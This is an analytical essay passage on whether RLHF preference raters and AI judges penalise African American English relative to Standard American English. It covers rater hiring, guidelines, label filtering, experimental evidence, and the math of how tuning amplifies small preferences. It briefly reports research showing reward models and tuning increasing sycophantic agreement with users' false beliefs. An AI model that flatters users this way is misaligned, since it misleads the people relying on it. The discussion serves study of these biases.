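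Under Meta's last rule, a candidate who differed from the team on five of 31 questions failed. Someone who cared less than the team about polish could fail this way. Tolerating AAE is a less likely reason for failing, because the questions asked about ordinary prompts and answers, which rarely contain it. Dialect more plausibly mattered in OpenAI's test of sensitive speech. Mire and colleagues cite research showing that people who label toxic language are more likely to call tweets offensive if they are in AAE. If OpenAI's researchers shared that tendency, candidates who did not share it would have scored lower.

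Some evidence suggests that the screening did not make raters more alike. OpenAI's screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a second group from the same vendors, who had taken no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. These figures count against the idea that an agreement test imposes the developer's taste on an otherwise varied group, but both groups could already have shared a norm, which would raise agreement in each. At Anthropic, which did not filter for agreement, raters matched the researchers' choices only about 63% of the time, though the prompts and responses differed too much to compare the companies fairly.

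### What the guidelines reward

Ouyang and colleagues put "Writing in clear language" first among their examples of helpful behaviour, but they leave raters to decide what is clear. "The air so dry" is clear to anyone who knows AAE and probably to most people who don't. "Sue be singing" is easy to misread as a statement about what Sue is doing now. A rater who finds either sentence jarring could call it unclear in good faith.

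Anthropic gave less direction. Its researchers largely let raters "use their own intuitions" about what was helpful, which avoided the risk of a badly worded rule but left every rater's existing norms in place. The researchers also sent regular workers a list of things to try with the model, such as having it rewrite a Reddit post in the style of "a more sophisticated and professional New York Times article". The suggestion was reasonable, since users do ask for such rewrites and the response ought to be in prestigious English. But it would be a problem if a reward model learned to favour the same style when users had not asked for it.

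Wang and colleagues' guidelines are the most detailed of these. Raters score each response for correctness, coherence, complexity, length and overall helpfulness before they compare the two. Small grammatical errors "may be used to distinguish between two equal-looking responses" but should not otherwise affect the ranking unless they make a response much harder to read. So if the SAE answer about deserts were wrong and the AAE answer right, a rater who followed the rules would choose the AAE answer.

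When both answers are right, the same rule works against AAE. A matched pair is a case of "two equal-looking responses", and a rater who regards "be cold" as an error may break the tie by choosing the SAE answer. A rater who regards it as a dialect feature may instead follow the guidelines' recommendation to choose the shorter response in a tie, which is the AAE answer by two words. Two conscientious raters could therefore give opposite labels under the same instructions, depending on whether they think AAE has rules.

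Other parts of the guidelines are just as open to interpretation. Raters tick one box for "awkward phrasing" and another for style changes, which they judge partly against the user's and assistant's earlier messages. The instructions don't cover whether replying in SAE to a user who writes in AAE counts as a style change. They do set specific penalties for replying in a different language. For example, a reply to a Chinese question loses two points for coherence if it is in English and four if it is in Japanese.

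These rules do less to favor prestige vocabulary. Raters score the language of each response on a scale from what a small child could follow to what requires postgraduate training, but this score should usually not directly affect the ranking. They should mark down a response that is needlessly hard for an average adult, so the answer about "nocturnal temperatures in arid regions" might well lose. If the responses tie on everything else, raters may follow their own taste for simple or complex language.

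The raters' written explanations suggest that they mostly followed such guidance. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), on an earlier NVIDIA dataset, describes how a language model sorted the reasons raters gave for their choices. Only 5.9% of explanations mentioned style, which the researchers took as a sign that their guidance to focus on substance had worked. In the newer dataset, about half of the explanations contained a word associated with coherence, such as "clear" or "confusing". But explanations are weak evidence about norms. Raters knew which reasons fit the guidelines, and a rater put off by "ain't" could honestly write that the other response was clearer. Milroy's point about reasons found afterwards also applies. Controlled experiments on what raters choose are a better test.

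Wang and colleagues told raters to write their explanations in complete sentences with "no grammatical/spelling errors". Raters who repeatedly remove nonstandard forms from their own writing may find it harder to overlook them in a response, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Discarded labels and hurried ones

Many developers collect several labels for each pair and discard those that look unreliable. Wang and colleagues had three to five raters judge each pair. Each rater picked the better response and scored the difference from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). The researchers then kept "the three annotations that agree most with each other". If those three still differed widely, they dropped the pair because they thought the task was too subjective or raters had missed something important.

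Suppose five raters judge the desert pair. Three consider the SAE answer slightly better and two consider the AAE answer slightly better. Averaging all five labels would give SAE a lead of 0.2, which rounds to a tie, and the researchers left ties out of reward model training. Their rule instead keeps only the three matching labels, so the pair enters training as a preference for SAE. The rule strengthens whichever norm is more common in the pool, so it would favour the AAE answer if most of the raters did. In pools like those described above, the more common norm is unlikely to be that of AAE speakers.

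Filtering out outliers can remove mistakes, such as when four raters notice that a response gives the wrong date and the fifth does not. But it goes wrong when raters differ because they know different varieties of English, and agreement scores don't distinguish the two cases. Filtering can also make raters seem to agree more than they did. The dataset has a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, but the researchers attribute this partly to having removed the outliers.

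Discarding comparisons in which raters had little or no preference weakens the effect of a mild dialect penalty. OpenAI encouraged raters to mark responses of similar quality as tied, then dropped the ties. Anthropic dropped comparisons in which the rater chose the weakest available preference, so a slight preference for the Standard American English answer, marked as such, would have had no effect on its reward model.

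Time pressure could make form matter more, because a rater can see "ain't" at a glance but may have to search the web to find out why deserts get cold. Anthropic's researchers paid MTurk workers by the task, which they say "incentivized quicker conversations", and these workers supplied 80 to 85% of each week's comparisons from the regular group. The researchers did not expect much fact-checking from raters, who often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work. These raters rewarded how an answer looked over something they could have checked, though the example does not involve dialect. NVIDIA required raters to explain every choice in writing, which should slow them down a little.

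Most information about how preference raters are hired and instructed comes from a few unusually open documents. Mire and colleagues write that there is "limited visibility into who is annotating most reward datasets". Even the open documents omit much that is relevant to studying language norms. They give a rater's country or race but not the varieties of English the rater speaks. Outsiders usually can't find out how long a rater had been working or what the rater had read beforehand.

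### When the rater is a language model

Several widely used preference datasets had no human raters. Wang and colleagues list nine general-purpose preference datasets, including their own. OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled two of them, UltraFeedback and Nectar, and two more combine earlier datasets that people or language models had labelled.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 as the rater for *UltraFeedback*. They collected 63,967 instructions and had four language models, drawn from a pool of 17, respond to each. They then showed GPT-4 each instruction with its four responses and a written description of what each score from 1 to 5 meant. GPT-4 wrote a rationale and scored every response for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They averaged these four scores to give each response an overall mark, and paired responses to the same instruction that had different marks,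 which produced about 340,000 preference pairs.

A rubric of this kind can pass on a norm without mentioning grammar. The AI judge's prompt includes the developer's description of a helpful response, and the judge decides whether a text fits it using associations from its training, where helpful explanations may have been overwhelmingly in SAE. Suppose it gives the SAE answer about deserts a 5 on all four aspects and the AAE answer a 4 for helpfulness and a 5 on the rest. The averages are 5 and 4.75, so the pair goes into the dataset with the SAE answer preferred. Forty people would interpret "helpful" somewhat differently, and some of their differences would cancel out, but this happens less with a single AI judge because it applies much the same interpretation to every response.

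Cui and colleagues included strong and weak models from the same families, so that each family's typical style would appear in both good and bad responses and a reward model could not treat that style as a sign of quality. This would not correct a stylistic bias in GPT-4's ratings, which determined which responses counted as good. Their main evidence for the labels is that a reward model trained only on them predicted human choices 66.8% of the time, on average, across four other datasets. That is well above chance, but it cannot rule out that the labels reflect a norm shared by the human raters in those datasets.

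*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compares policies tuned on three subsets of UltraFeedback, containing responses from its highest-, middle- and lowest-scoring models. The policies performed about equally well overall, which suggested to the researchers that GPT-4's judgments of the responses mattered more than the strength of the models that wrote them.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) still uses AI labelling, with a large language model scoring responses on the same four aspects. The researchers chose AI labelling because it is cheaper and more reproducible, but did not intend it to replace human judgement entirely. Their judge scores each response separately, whereas GPT-4 received four at once. If Kondapally and colleagues' finding about ratings of speakers also holds for ratings of quality, separate scoring should produce a smaller dialect gap.

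Developers can also give the guidelines written for human raters directly to an AI judge. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model that writes an assessment before giving a score. They put the guidelines in its prompt and rewarded it for matching the human raters' scores. Any norm in the guidelines could then affect the model in two ways, through their wording in the prompt and through the scores of raters who had followed them.

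### Raters under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that working conditions also affect raters' choices, so the same person may choose differently after weeks of stressful work. They expect raters under sustained strain to favour responses that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation, especially when the prompt concerns distress or loneliness.

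Their argument begins with simple arithmetic. Let p0 be the probability that an unstrained rater prefers response A, f the share of labels that strained raters give, and d the amount by which strain raises the probability. The average across all labels is then

p = p0 + f × d

If 20% of labels come from strained raters, and strain raises their probability of preferring A to B by 0.15, the average probability rises by 0.03, from 0.50 to 0.53. A reward model that fitted this exactly would score A about 0.12 higher than B. Collecting more labels would not remove the shift, because it is always in the same direction.

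Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that raters who share a vendor and a schedule may shift together. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the data would be about as informative as data from 48 independent raters. This correlation makes the shift harder to measure, because labels from 1,000 raters look like more evidence than they are, but it does not make the shift larger.

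All of these values are illustrative, and the paper contains no measurements of raters. Its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers look at violent and abusive material for long periods. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that they have little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot responses. The little that OpenAI published suggests its raters were not strained. Of the 19 who answered its survey, 18 found the work enjoyable and none called the pay unfair, though the survey was voluntary and small. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also plan a pilot study comparing three versions of the open model Tulu 3 on 200 prompts. It could show whether their measures of emotional style are reliable, but not whether strained raters caused that style. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the new preference pairs for Tulu 3, so the pilot would partly test whether an AI judge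 can pass on the pattern.

The proposal concerns emotional tone, not grammar, but the same arithmetic applies to any leaning that raters share. If 60% of raters choose the SAE version of a matched pair with probability 0.8, and the rest are indifferent, the average probability is 0.68. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would look for a change over time, which would not reveal a stable norm like this one. Fatigue might still strengthen the norm if tired raters rely more on surface form. A developer could check by giving raters comparable matched pairs at the start and end of a shift and seeing whether the SAE version wins more often at the end.

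## Whether preference raters reward particular forms of English

To test directly whether raters penalize AAE, researchers could show people the two answers about desert nights and ask which is better. None of the studies cited here ran such a test with human raters. Some researchers varied a text's vocabulary but not its dialect, some asked people whether AAE posts were offensive, and others gave dialect pairs to AI judges. The vocabulary experiments most resemble real preference labelling, and they found at most a small effect.

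### A taste for certain words

Chatbots overuse words such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore". Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether raters could be the cause. They used two versions of Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta. Base has only learned to continue text, while Instruct has also been tuned with methods that include direct preference optimization.

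They first looked for words that became more common with tuning. They took 9,853 abstracts of biomedical papers from 2020, gave the first half of each to Base and Instruct, and had both write the rest. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in Base's continuations and 51.4 times in Instruct's. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and it used 813 of those significantly more often than the human authors did in the real second halves. Tuning involves more than preference pairs, so this comparison can't show by itself that raters caused the change.

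To make pairs for people to judge, Juzek and Ward had GPT-4o reduce 50 abstracts to keywords and had Llama Instruct write 500 new abstracts from each list. They discarded any that were too long or too short, and any that contained one of 21 words already known as signs of AI writing, including "delve". They scored the remaining 8,710 abstracts by adding up points for each word. A word's points were the percentage by which Instruct used it more than Base, divided by 1,000, so one "underscore" added 2.8 points and one "of" added almost nothing. For each topic they paired the highest-scoring abstract with the lowest-scoring one, and they kept the 30 pairs with the largest score gaps and similar lengths. In these pairs, the higher-scoring abstracts averaged 7.2 points and 105 words, and the lower-scoring ones averaged 1.7 points and 104 words.

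Both abstracts in each pair are in SAE, so the experiment tests prestige vocabulary rather than dialect. Llama generated each abstract separately from the keywords, so the two may differ in sentence structure or emphasis as well as in word choice. Juzek and Ward looked through the pairs for such differences and saw no clear pattern.

Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people in countries of the Global South where English is an official or widely used language, because technology companies often hire raters there. About 90% were in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia. Each participant saw 20 of the pairs and chose the abstract they preferred overall from each. Juzek and Ward then excluded 187 people, mostly for failing attention checks, which were abstracts with an instruction in the middle to click on the left button. That left 4,039 ratings, or about 135 per pair.

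Participants chose the word-rich abstract 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant (p < 0.01), but their main test treats the ratings as independent, when in fact about 213 people were judging the same 30 pairs. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gives the same 52.4%, with a z-score of 33.2, but that score measures the distance from zero. The relevant comparison is with 50%, which is what coin flips would produce:

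standard error = 0.524/33.2 = 0.016

distance from chance = (0.524-0.5)/0.016 = 1.5 standard errors

Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 49% to 55%, so the experiment suggests but does not establish that raters like these words.

The result also reversed when the word-rich abstract contained "nuanced". Participants chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. (These figures imply that about eight of the 30 pairs contained the word.) Juzek and Ward had not planned this comparison, and they suggest that the word may have stuck out to participants and put them off.

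Participants leaned against abstracts containing "nuanced", which fits poorly with the theory that raters' tastes explain the overused words, because "nuanced" had the largest increase. A single "nuanced" adds 8.3 points to an abstract's score, more than the average total for the word-rich abstracts, so these abstracts scored as the most typical of tuned Llama. Tastes may have changed in the meantime, since the people whose choices shaped Llama 3.2 were working before most readers had learned to spot AI vocabulary. The score is also unreliable for rare words, because 0.6 per million in a corpus of 2.3 million words amounts to one or two occurrences.

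### Where "delve" came from

An earlier experiment, reported in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024), found no overall preference for such words. Juzek and Ward identified 21 words that ChatGPT-3.5 overused and that had become much more common in biomedical abstracts since 2020 for no obvious reason. "Delves", for example, rose from 0.21 to 14.38 per million words by 2024. They had ChatGPT write pairs of short abstracts, one with at least three of the words and one with none, and asked 201 participants in India which they preferred. After exclusions, they had 607 ratings of 30 pairs. Participants slightly favoured the abstracts without the words, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.174).

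In half of the pairs, one abstract used "delve" in its first sentence. For example, one began "This study delves into the impacts of maintaining mean arterial blood pressure", while its partner used "explores". Participants preferred the abstract without the words in about 58% of these pairs. In the other 15 pairs, about 52% preferred the abstract with the words. That is close to the later result but far from significant in so small a sample.

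Juzek and Ward suspect that participants associated "delve" with chatbots. They also think that forcing ChatGPT to use particular words made some abstracts worse. For instance, the blood-pressure abstract ends with the claim that its findings "surpass previous knowledge", and a reader could dislike that sentence without minding the word "surpass". In the 2025 experiment, they avoided this problem by letting Llama write freely and sorting the results afterwards.

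A popular explanation for ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve" is that the word is common in the English of the African workers who rated its responses, particularly in Nigeria. Juzek and Ward trace the idea to a 2024 column by Alex Hern in the Guardian. If this were true, raters would have passed a feature of their own variety of English on to the model, and users elsewhere would have found the result odd. This would reverse the usual social positions, since the people with less power would have set the norm.

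There is little evidence for this claim. Juzek and Ward searched the International Corpus of English, a collection of texts from many countries, and did not find that the 21 words were especially common in any variety. This is a weak test because most of the national samples contain about a million words, and "delve" occurs about once per million words in Wikipedia. If Nigerian writers used it three times as often, their sample would contain about three or four instances instead of one, and a difference that small could be due to chance. Juzek and Ward wrote in 2025 that follow-up work had not substantiated the claim, which seems right. Their 2025 experiment can't settle the question because they removed "delve" from the abstracts and recruited no comparison group in Britain or the United States.

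Juzek and Ward offer two other explanations for such a preference. The first is that raters tend to be young and may simply have had the tastes of their generation, since almost all of the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots arrived. The second is that hurried raters may skim an unfamiliar scientific text and take certain words as a sign of quality. If so, the experiment probably understates the effect, because it excluded the participants who read least carefully, while a company might have kept some labels from such raters. Giving the same pairs to older and younger people in Lagos and London, with and without a time limit, would help to separate these explanations.

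### Who finds AAE offensive

Some of the best data on raters' attitudes to AAE comes from toxicity labelling, in which people judge whether posts are offensive so that developers can train content filters. Preference raters have a different task, choosing the better of two responses, and may reject an answer that says "the air so dry" even if they find nothing offensive in it.

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 social media posts were. Five posts, including one that began "ain't no problem in cutting ppl off", were in AAE and were chosen to contain neither vulgarity nor anti-Black content. Participants also answered questions about their attitudes, including language purism, the belief that there is a "correct" way of using English. Purism is very close to standard language ideology, and the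 researchers expected purists to rate the AAE posts as more toxic.

They found no significant relationship. White and Black participants also did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the posts as slightly more racist, but the correlation was only 0.089, so these beliefs accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. None of the attitudes predicted how offensive people found the AAE posts.

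In a second study, which was closer to ordinary labelling work, 173 people rated 571 posts, 270 of them in AAE, with six raters per post. Conservative participants rated the AAE posts as more offensive and more racist, and people with traditional values rated them as more offensive. But these posts could contain swearing and slurs, and in the first study conservative and traditional participants had also objected more to swearing in non-AAE posts. Some of the apparent reaction to dialect may therefore have been a reaction to swearing.

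The result for purism is evidence against the simple idea that people who believe in correct English give AAE worse labels. It is less clear how much this applies to preference raters, because incorrect grammar is an obvious reason to prefer one answer to another, even though it is not usually offensive. If Milroy is right that nearly everyone in a country like the United States believes in a standard, it may also be hard to separate believers from the rest with a questionnaire. Neither study included SAE versions of the AAE posts, so the studies can show which people rate AAE more harshly than others do, but not whether people in general rate it more harshly than SAE.

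Sap and colleagues also ran what they describe as a pilot analysis of Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. Its scores for AAE posts correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people high in purism than with those of people low in purism (a difference in correlation of 0.14). An automatic scorer may therefore agree more closely with one group of labellers even when the groups' average ratings barely differ.

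Whether raters know a dialect may matter more than their race. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected emotion labels for 875 tweets from Los Angeles. Three of their labellers were African Americans who spoke African American English (AAE), and nine did not speak it. The AAE speakers generally saw more emotion in the tweets, but the other labellers saw more disgust in tweets with many AAE features. Their labels also depended more on AAE features that involve profanity. Three people can't represent all AAE speakers, and tweets are far more emotional than most chatbot answers. But a rater who sees disgust in a friendly AAE response might reject it as rude, whatever the rater thinks of its grammar.

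### What AI judges do with dialect

Researchers have tested language models on dialect far more directly than they have tested preference raters. Much of this work builds on Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who adapted the matched guise method from sociolinguistics, in which people listen to recordings in different varieties or languages and say what they think of each speaker. Hofmann and colleagues gave language models short texts in AAE and SAE and asked what the person who said each one was like. As Kondapally and colleagues recount, the models were more likely to associate AAE with words such as "dirty" and "lazy". Larger models and models trained with human feedback did no better.

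Training on people's preferences can make a model less openly racist while leaving its associations with AAE in place. Those associations may come from the model's pretraining text, without raters adding to or removing them. An AI judge built from such a model could therefore have a dialect bias before it is given any preference pairs.

People make similar associations. According to the University of Chicago's *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*, Sharese King, one of Hofmann's co-authors, had earlier found that people perceived speakers who gave an alibi in AAE as more criminal.

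The models in Kondapally and colleagues' experiment judged speakers rather than answers, but some of the traits they rated are close to what a developer might ask an AI judge to score. When the three models rated each tweet separately, the gaps were largest for articulation, incoherence and lack of sophistication. The gap for articulation was between 0.59 and 0.69 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect by the usual convention, while the gap for determination was negligible. NVIDIA's guidelines ask for a coherence score, and a judge that associates AAE with incoherence could easily lower that score for a coherent response. When the models saw the two tweets side by side, telling them which dialect each was in did not reduce the gaps, and it widened them for DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT model.

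Essay scoring is closer to judging answers. Ocumpaugh and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 score essays altered to contain AAE features, building on an earlier experiment with human graders. Siedahmed and colleagues give two summaries of the results that are hard to reconcile. In one, they write that GPT-4 was slightly less biased than humans and that, at low temperature (which makes a model's output less random), it consistently scored bad essays below good essays with AAE features. In the other, they write that GPT reacted more strongly to AAE than to a bad essay. Both could be true at different settings, or one could describe the scores and the other the written feedback. GPT-4 also often misidentified the parts of speech it flagged, so its explanations were a poor guide to what had lowered the score. On short maths answers, by contrast, Siedahmed and colleagues found that standardizing one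 dialect feature made no significant difference to GPT-4o's scores.

The experiment most like a preference judgement is in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026). The researchers used Google's Gemini to translate 17,495 tweets from AAE into SAE, kept the 17,479 that it translated successfully, and split each version into a beginning and a continuation. They then showed six open models a beginning and asked which of two continuations was better. For example, after "But I ain't doing no dishes", the models chose between "Imma stay in my room" and "I'm going to stay in my room". Five of the six models chose the second.

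A model that simply preferred consistency would choose AAE after AAE and SAE after SAE. These are the results for a test set of 2,000 pairs:

| Model | Chose AAE after AAE | Chose SAE after SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 89.1% |
| Phi-3 | 32.6% | 79.7% |
| Mistral | 29.5% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.8% | 75.5% |
| Gemma-3 | 42.9% | 82.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41.3% | 88.6% |

All six models matched the user's variety of English most of the time when it was Standard American English (SAE), but less than half the time when it was African American English (AAE). In the researchers' main audit, Gemma-3 was an exception and chose AAE in response to AAE 63.4% of the time. The researchers caution against comparing the two sets of results directly, but Gemma-3's result differs by 20 points between them, which makes the exception hard to rely on.

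A rival explanation is that the models prefer machine-written text. People wrote the AAE continuations, often with the spelling and slang of social media, while Gemini wrote the SAE ones. A model that favored tidy, machine-written sentences would choose SAE most of the time even if AAE grammar had no effect on its choices. This can't explain the results of Kondapally and colleagues, because crowd workers wrote the SAE versions of their tweets. Together, the two studies provide stronger evidence than either does alone, although one measured traits and the other measured which continuation the models chose as better.

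The researchers also measured the probability the models assigned to each continuation, and compared tweets containing different AAE features. In every model, the lean toward SAE was strongest for tweets with negative concord. Habitual "be" and similar markers had a weaker effect. If this carried over to the answer about deserts, "it ain't no clouds" would hurt it more than "nights be cold". But a model can assign a phrase a low probability without rating it worse, so these results are stronger evidence of what the models predict than of what they would reward.

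Dialect can change other labels too. In the same study, the models classified tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Between 13% and 48% of tweets, depending on the model, got a different label in SAE than in AAE, even after the researchers excluded cases where translation seemed to have affected the label. Some of these differences could come from misunderstanding AAE, which would be a problem for an AI judge even if it favored neither variety.

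These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and developers can now use much stronger ones as judges. A stronger model might understand AAE better but may still show the stereotypes, given Hofmann and colleagues' finding about model size.

### The missing experiment

An experiment in which people choose between AAE and SAE versions of the same chatbot answer would connect the essay research to the research on reward models. The studies above are similar, but none includes this comparison. Someone may have run such an experiment elsewhere.

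In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) had native speakers of ten varieties of English, including AAE, evaluate ChatGPT's replies to prompts in their own variety. The speakers found various problems in the replies to nonstandard varieties. The study shows how ChatGPT treats people who write in AAE, but the speakers did not choose between two versions of the same reply.

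*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* also comes close to testing whether raters reward particular forms of English. The researchers adjusted the models' internal activity to make them continue AAE tweets in AAE more often. Three native AAE speakers then compared the adjusted and unadjusted continuations of 200 tweets without knowing which was which. They judged the adjusted version the better dialect match in 73.0% of cases and the unadjusted one in 9.8%, and they usually found the adjusted version more natural as well. However, these speakers belonged to the research team, and they were judging whether a tweet continued in the right dialect, not whether an answer was good. A rater who agreed with all their judgments could still prefer explanations written in SAE.

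They also flagged 35.2% of the unadjusted continuations as exaggerated, compared with 5.1% of the adjusted ones. So when an ordinary language model does write AAE, the result may often read like the speech of Raspberry's cab driver. A rater who rejects such a response may know AAE well and be objecting to the imitation. The missing experiment would therefore need answers written or checked by AAE speakers.

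If raters chose the SAE answer 60% of the time, a study would need about 200 independent ratings to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the preference. It would need about 3,400 to have the same chance of detecting a preference as slight as the 52.4% that Juzek and Ward reported.

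## How a rater's preference becomes a reward and a model's style

Juzek and Ward's participants chose the word-rich abstract 52.4% of the time, a preference small enough to be due to chance. If the preference is real, standard training could still more than double the odds that a tuned model writes such an abstract. The same calculation applies to any form that raters favour, including SAE.

### The form term

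Suppose that a reward model's score has one part for content and one for form:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + w × f(y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and q is the quality of the content. The indicator f is 1 if the response has the form in question, such as SAE grammar or prestige vocabulary, and 0 otherwise. The form term, w, is the extra reward that the form earns for the same content. If the form is SAE, w is the dialect penalty measured in reward.

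In a matched pair the two content parts cancel, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the favoured form a winning probability of P = 1/(1+exp(-w)). If raters actually choose that form with probability p, the average loss is

-p × ln(P) - (1-p) × ln(1-P)

The slope of this loss as w changes is P - p, so the loss is lowest when P equals p. Solving for w gives ln(p/(1-p)), the logarithm of the raters' odds. For a 52.4% preference, w is ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096.

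A gap of 0.096 has little effect when the responses differ in content. If the response without the favoured form is better by 1, the response with it wins 28.8% of the time instead of 26.9%.

Pairs in which both responses have the same form contain no direct information about w. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a more general version of this for agreement with a user's false beliefs. In its model, whether agreeing responses get a higher average reward depends on the raters' log-odds, averaged over pairs in which one response agrees and the other corrects the user. A form can therefore win most comparisons and still get a lower average reward. Suppose SAE wins 60% of the time in nine kinds of pair, but only 1% of the time in a tenth, where users have asked for song lyrics in AAE. The average log-odds are (9 × 0.405 - 4.595)/10, or about -0.09, so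 SAE would get a slightly lower average reward than AAE.

In real preference data, ratings seem to depend partly on a response's form. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) models the reward as true usefulness plus a bonus for typical text, measured by the log-probability an untuned language model gives it. In 6,874 pairs of equally correct responses, as rated in HelpSteer, an earlier dataset in NVIDIA's series, the more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated weight on typicality was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the language model used to measure it. Some of this preference may reflect real quality, since equally correct responses can differ in how clear or complete they are.

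A bonus for typical text would penalise AAE wherever the untuned model assigns it a lower probability than SAE. But it would also penalise "nuanced", which untuned Llama hardly ever wrote, so the bonus is a poor explanation for a preference for prestige vocabulary.

### What tuning does to a small gap

The penalty that holds the policy near its starting version is a number, β, times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the policy that maximizes average reward minus this penalty:

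tuned probability of y = starting probability of y × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. The objective equals a constant minus β times the divergence between the policy and the distribution in the formula. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is the one in the formula.

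Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z(x). For a matched pair, tuning multiplies the odds of the favoured form by exp(w/β). Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries. If w is 0.096 and β is 0.1, the factor is exp(0.96), or about 2.6. A policy that was equally likely to write either version before tuning would write the favoured one 72% of the time afterwards.

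Since w is the logarithm of the raters' odds, the factor is those odds raised to the power 1/β, which is the tenth power when β is 0.1.

| Raters choose the form | Reward gap | Odds factor, β = 0.5 | Odds factor, β = 0.1 | Share after tuning from 50%, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52.4% | 0.096 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 72% |
| 55% | 0.201 | 1.5 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 60% | 0.405 | 2.3 | 58 | 98% |

Tuning magnifies the uncertainty too. The confidence interval around 52.4% runs from about 49% to 55%, which corresponds to factors from 0.67 to 7.4. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that tuning makes word-rich abstracts rarer.

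If β were 1 and raters chose the favoured form 60% of the time, a policy that started out writing it 50% of the time would end up writing it 60% of the time. At lower values of β, the policy favours the majority's choice more strongly than the raters did. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* attributes models' overweighting of majority opinions to the KL penalty. It proposes splitting the penalty in two, so that developers can control how varied the policy's output is separately from how close it stays to its starting version.

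The result also depends on the policy's starting probabilities. Suppose it answers SAE prompts in AAE once in 1,000 responses. A 60% lean toward SAE would cut that to about once in 58,000, and no user would notice. If it answers AAE prompts in AAE 30% of the time, the same lean would cut that to 0.7%, which users might well notice. A reward model with no dialect penalty would leave both rates unchanged. In the extreme case, which *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls preference collapse, a response with a starting probability of zero stays at zero however much raters like it. So removing the penalty would not by itself produce an assistant that writes AAE.

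### How far to trust the factor of 2.6

The calculation assumes unlimited preference data, a reward model that fits the data exactly and a policy that reaches the optimum. Real tuning usually stops short of the optimum, which would make the factor smaller. Reward models are also trained on only one label for many pairs, and a model that memorized those labels would learn gaps far larger than 0.096.

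The Bradley-Terry formula may also describe people's choices inaccurately. If so, the best-fitting rewards depend on which responses the developer sampled for comparison, as *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves. Two developers with identical raters could then get different form terms.

Finally, the factor applies to two responses with equally good content, but a policy's many possible responses also differ in content and other ways. According to Shapira and colleagues' analysis, a feature becomes more common only if responses with it have a higher average exp(r/β) than responses without it. Prestige vocabulary could therefore become rarer despite a positive form term if the responses that use it tend to have worse content.

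Experiments provide better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Shapira and colleagues gave public reward models prompts in which a user states a false belief, each with 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. The researchers then had a language model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As they chose from more responses, the selected response agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others.

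Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found larger effects on style. They tuned policies on Anthropic's helpfulness data, in which about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. A developer who compared the two groups would have found no preference for lists, but after tuning with three of their five reward models, about half of the policy's responses were lists. In the summarization data, by contrast, raters slightly preferred summaries that copied more from the original post, and copying doubled after tuning. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which examines the training data of widely used reward models, also concludes that standard methods magnify subtle skews in the data.

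### Majority votes

Some developers ask several raters about each pair and train on the majority's choice. Suppose each rater independently favours SAE with probability p. SAE wins a vote of three if all three choose it or exactly two do, which has a probability of

p³ + 3p²(1-p)

If p is 0.6, this comes to 0.216 + 0.432, or about 65%. With five raters voting, it rises to 68%. The reward model is fitted to these inflated figures, and tuning then inflates them further.

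| Raters per pair | Labels that favour SAE | Reward gap | Odds factor, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.41 | 58 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.61 | about 450 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.77 | about 2,100 |

If raters each favor one option 52.4% of the time, taking the majority vote of five raters raises that option's share of the labels to 54.5% and the odds factor from 2.6 to about 6.

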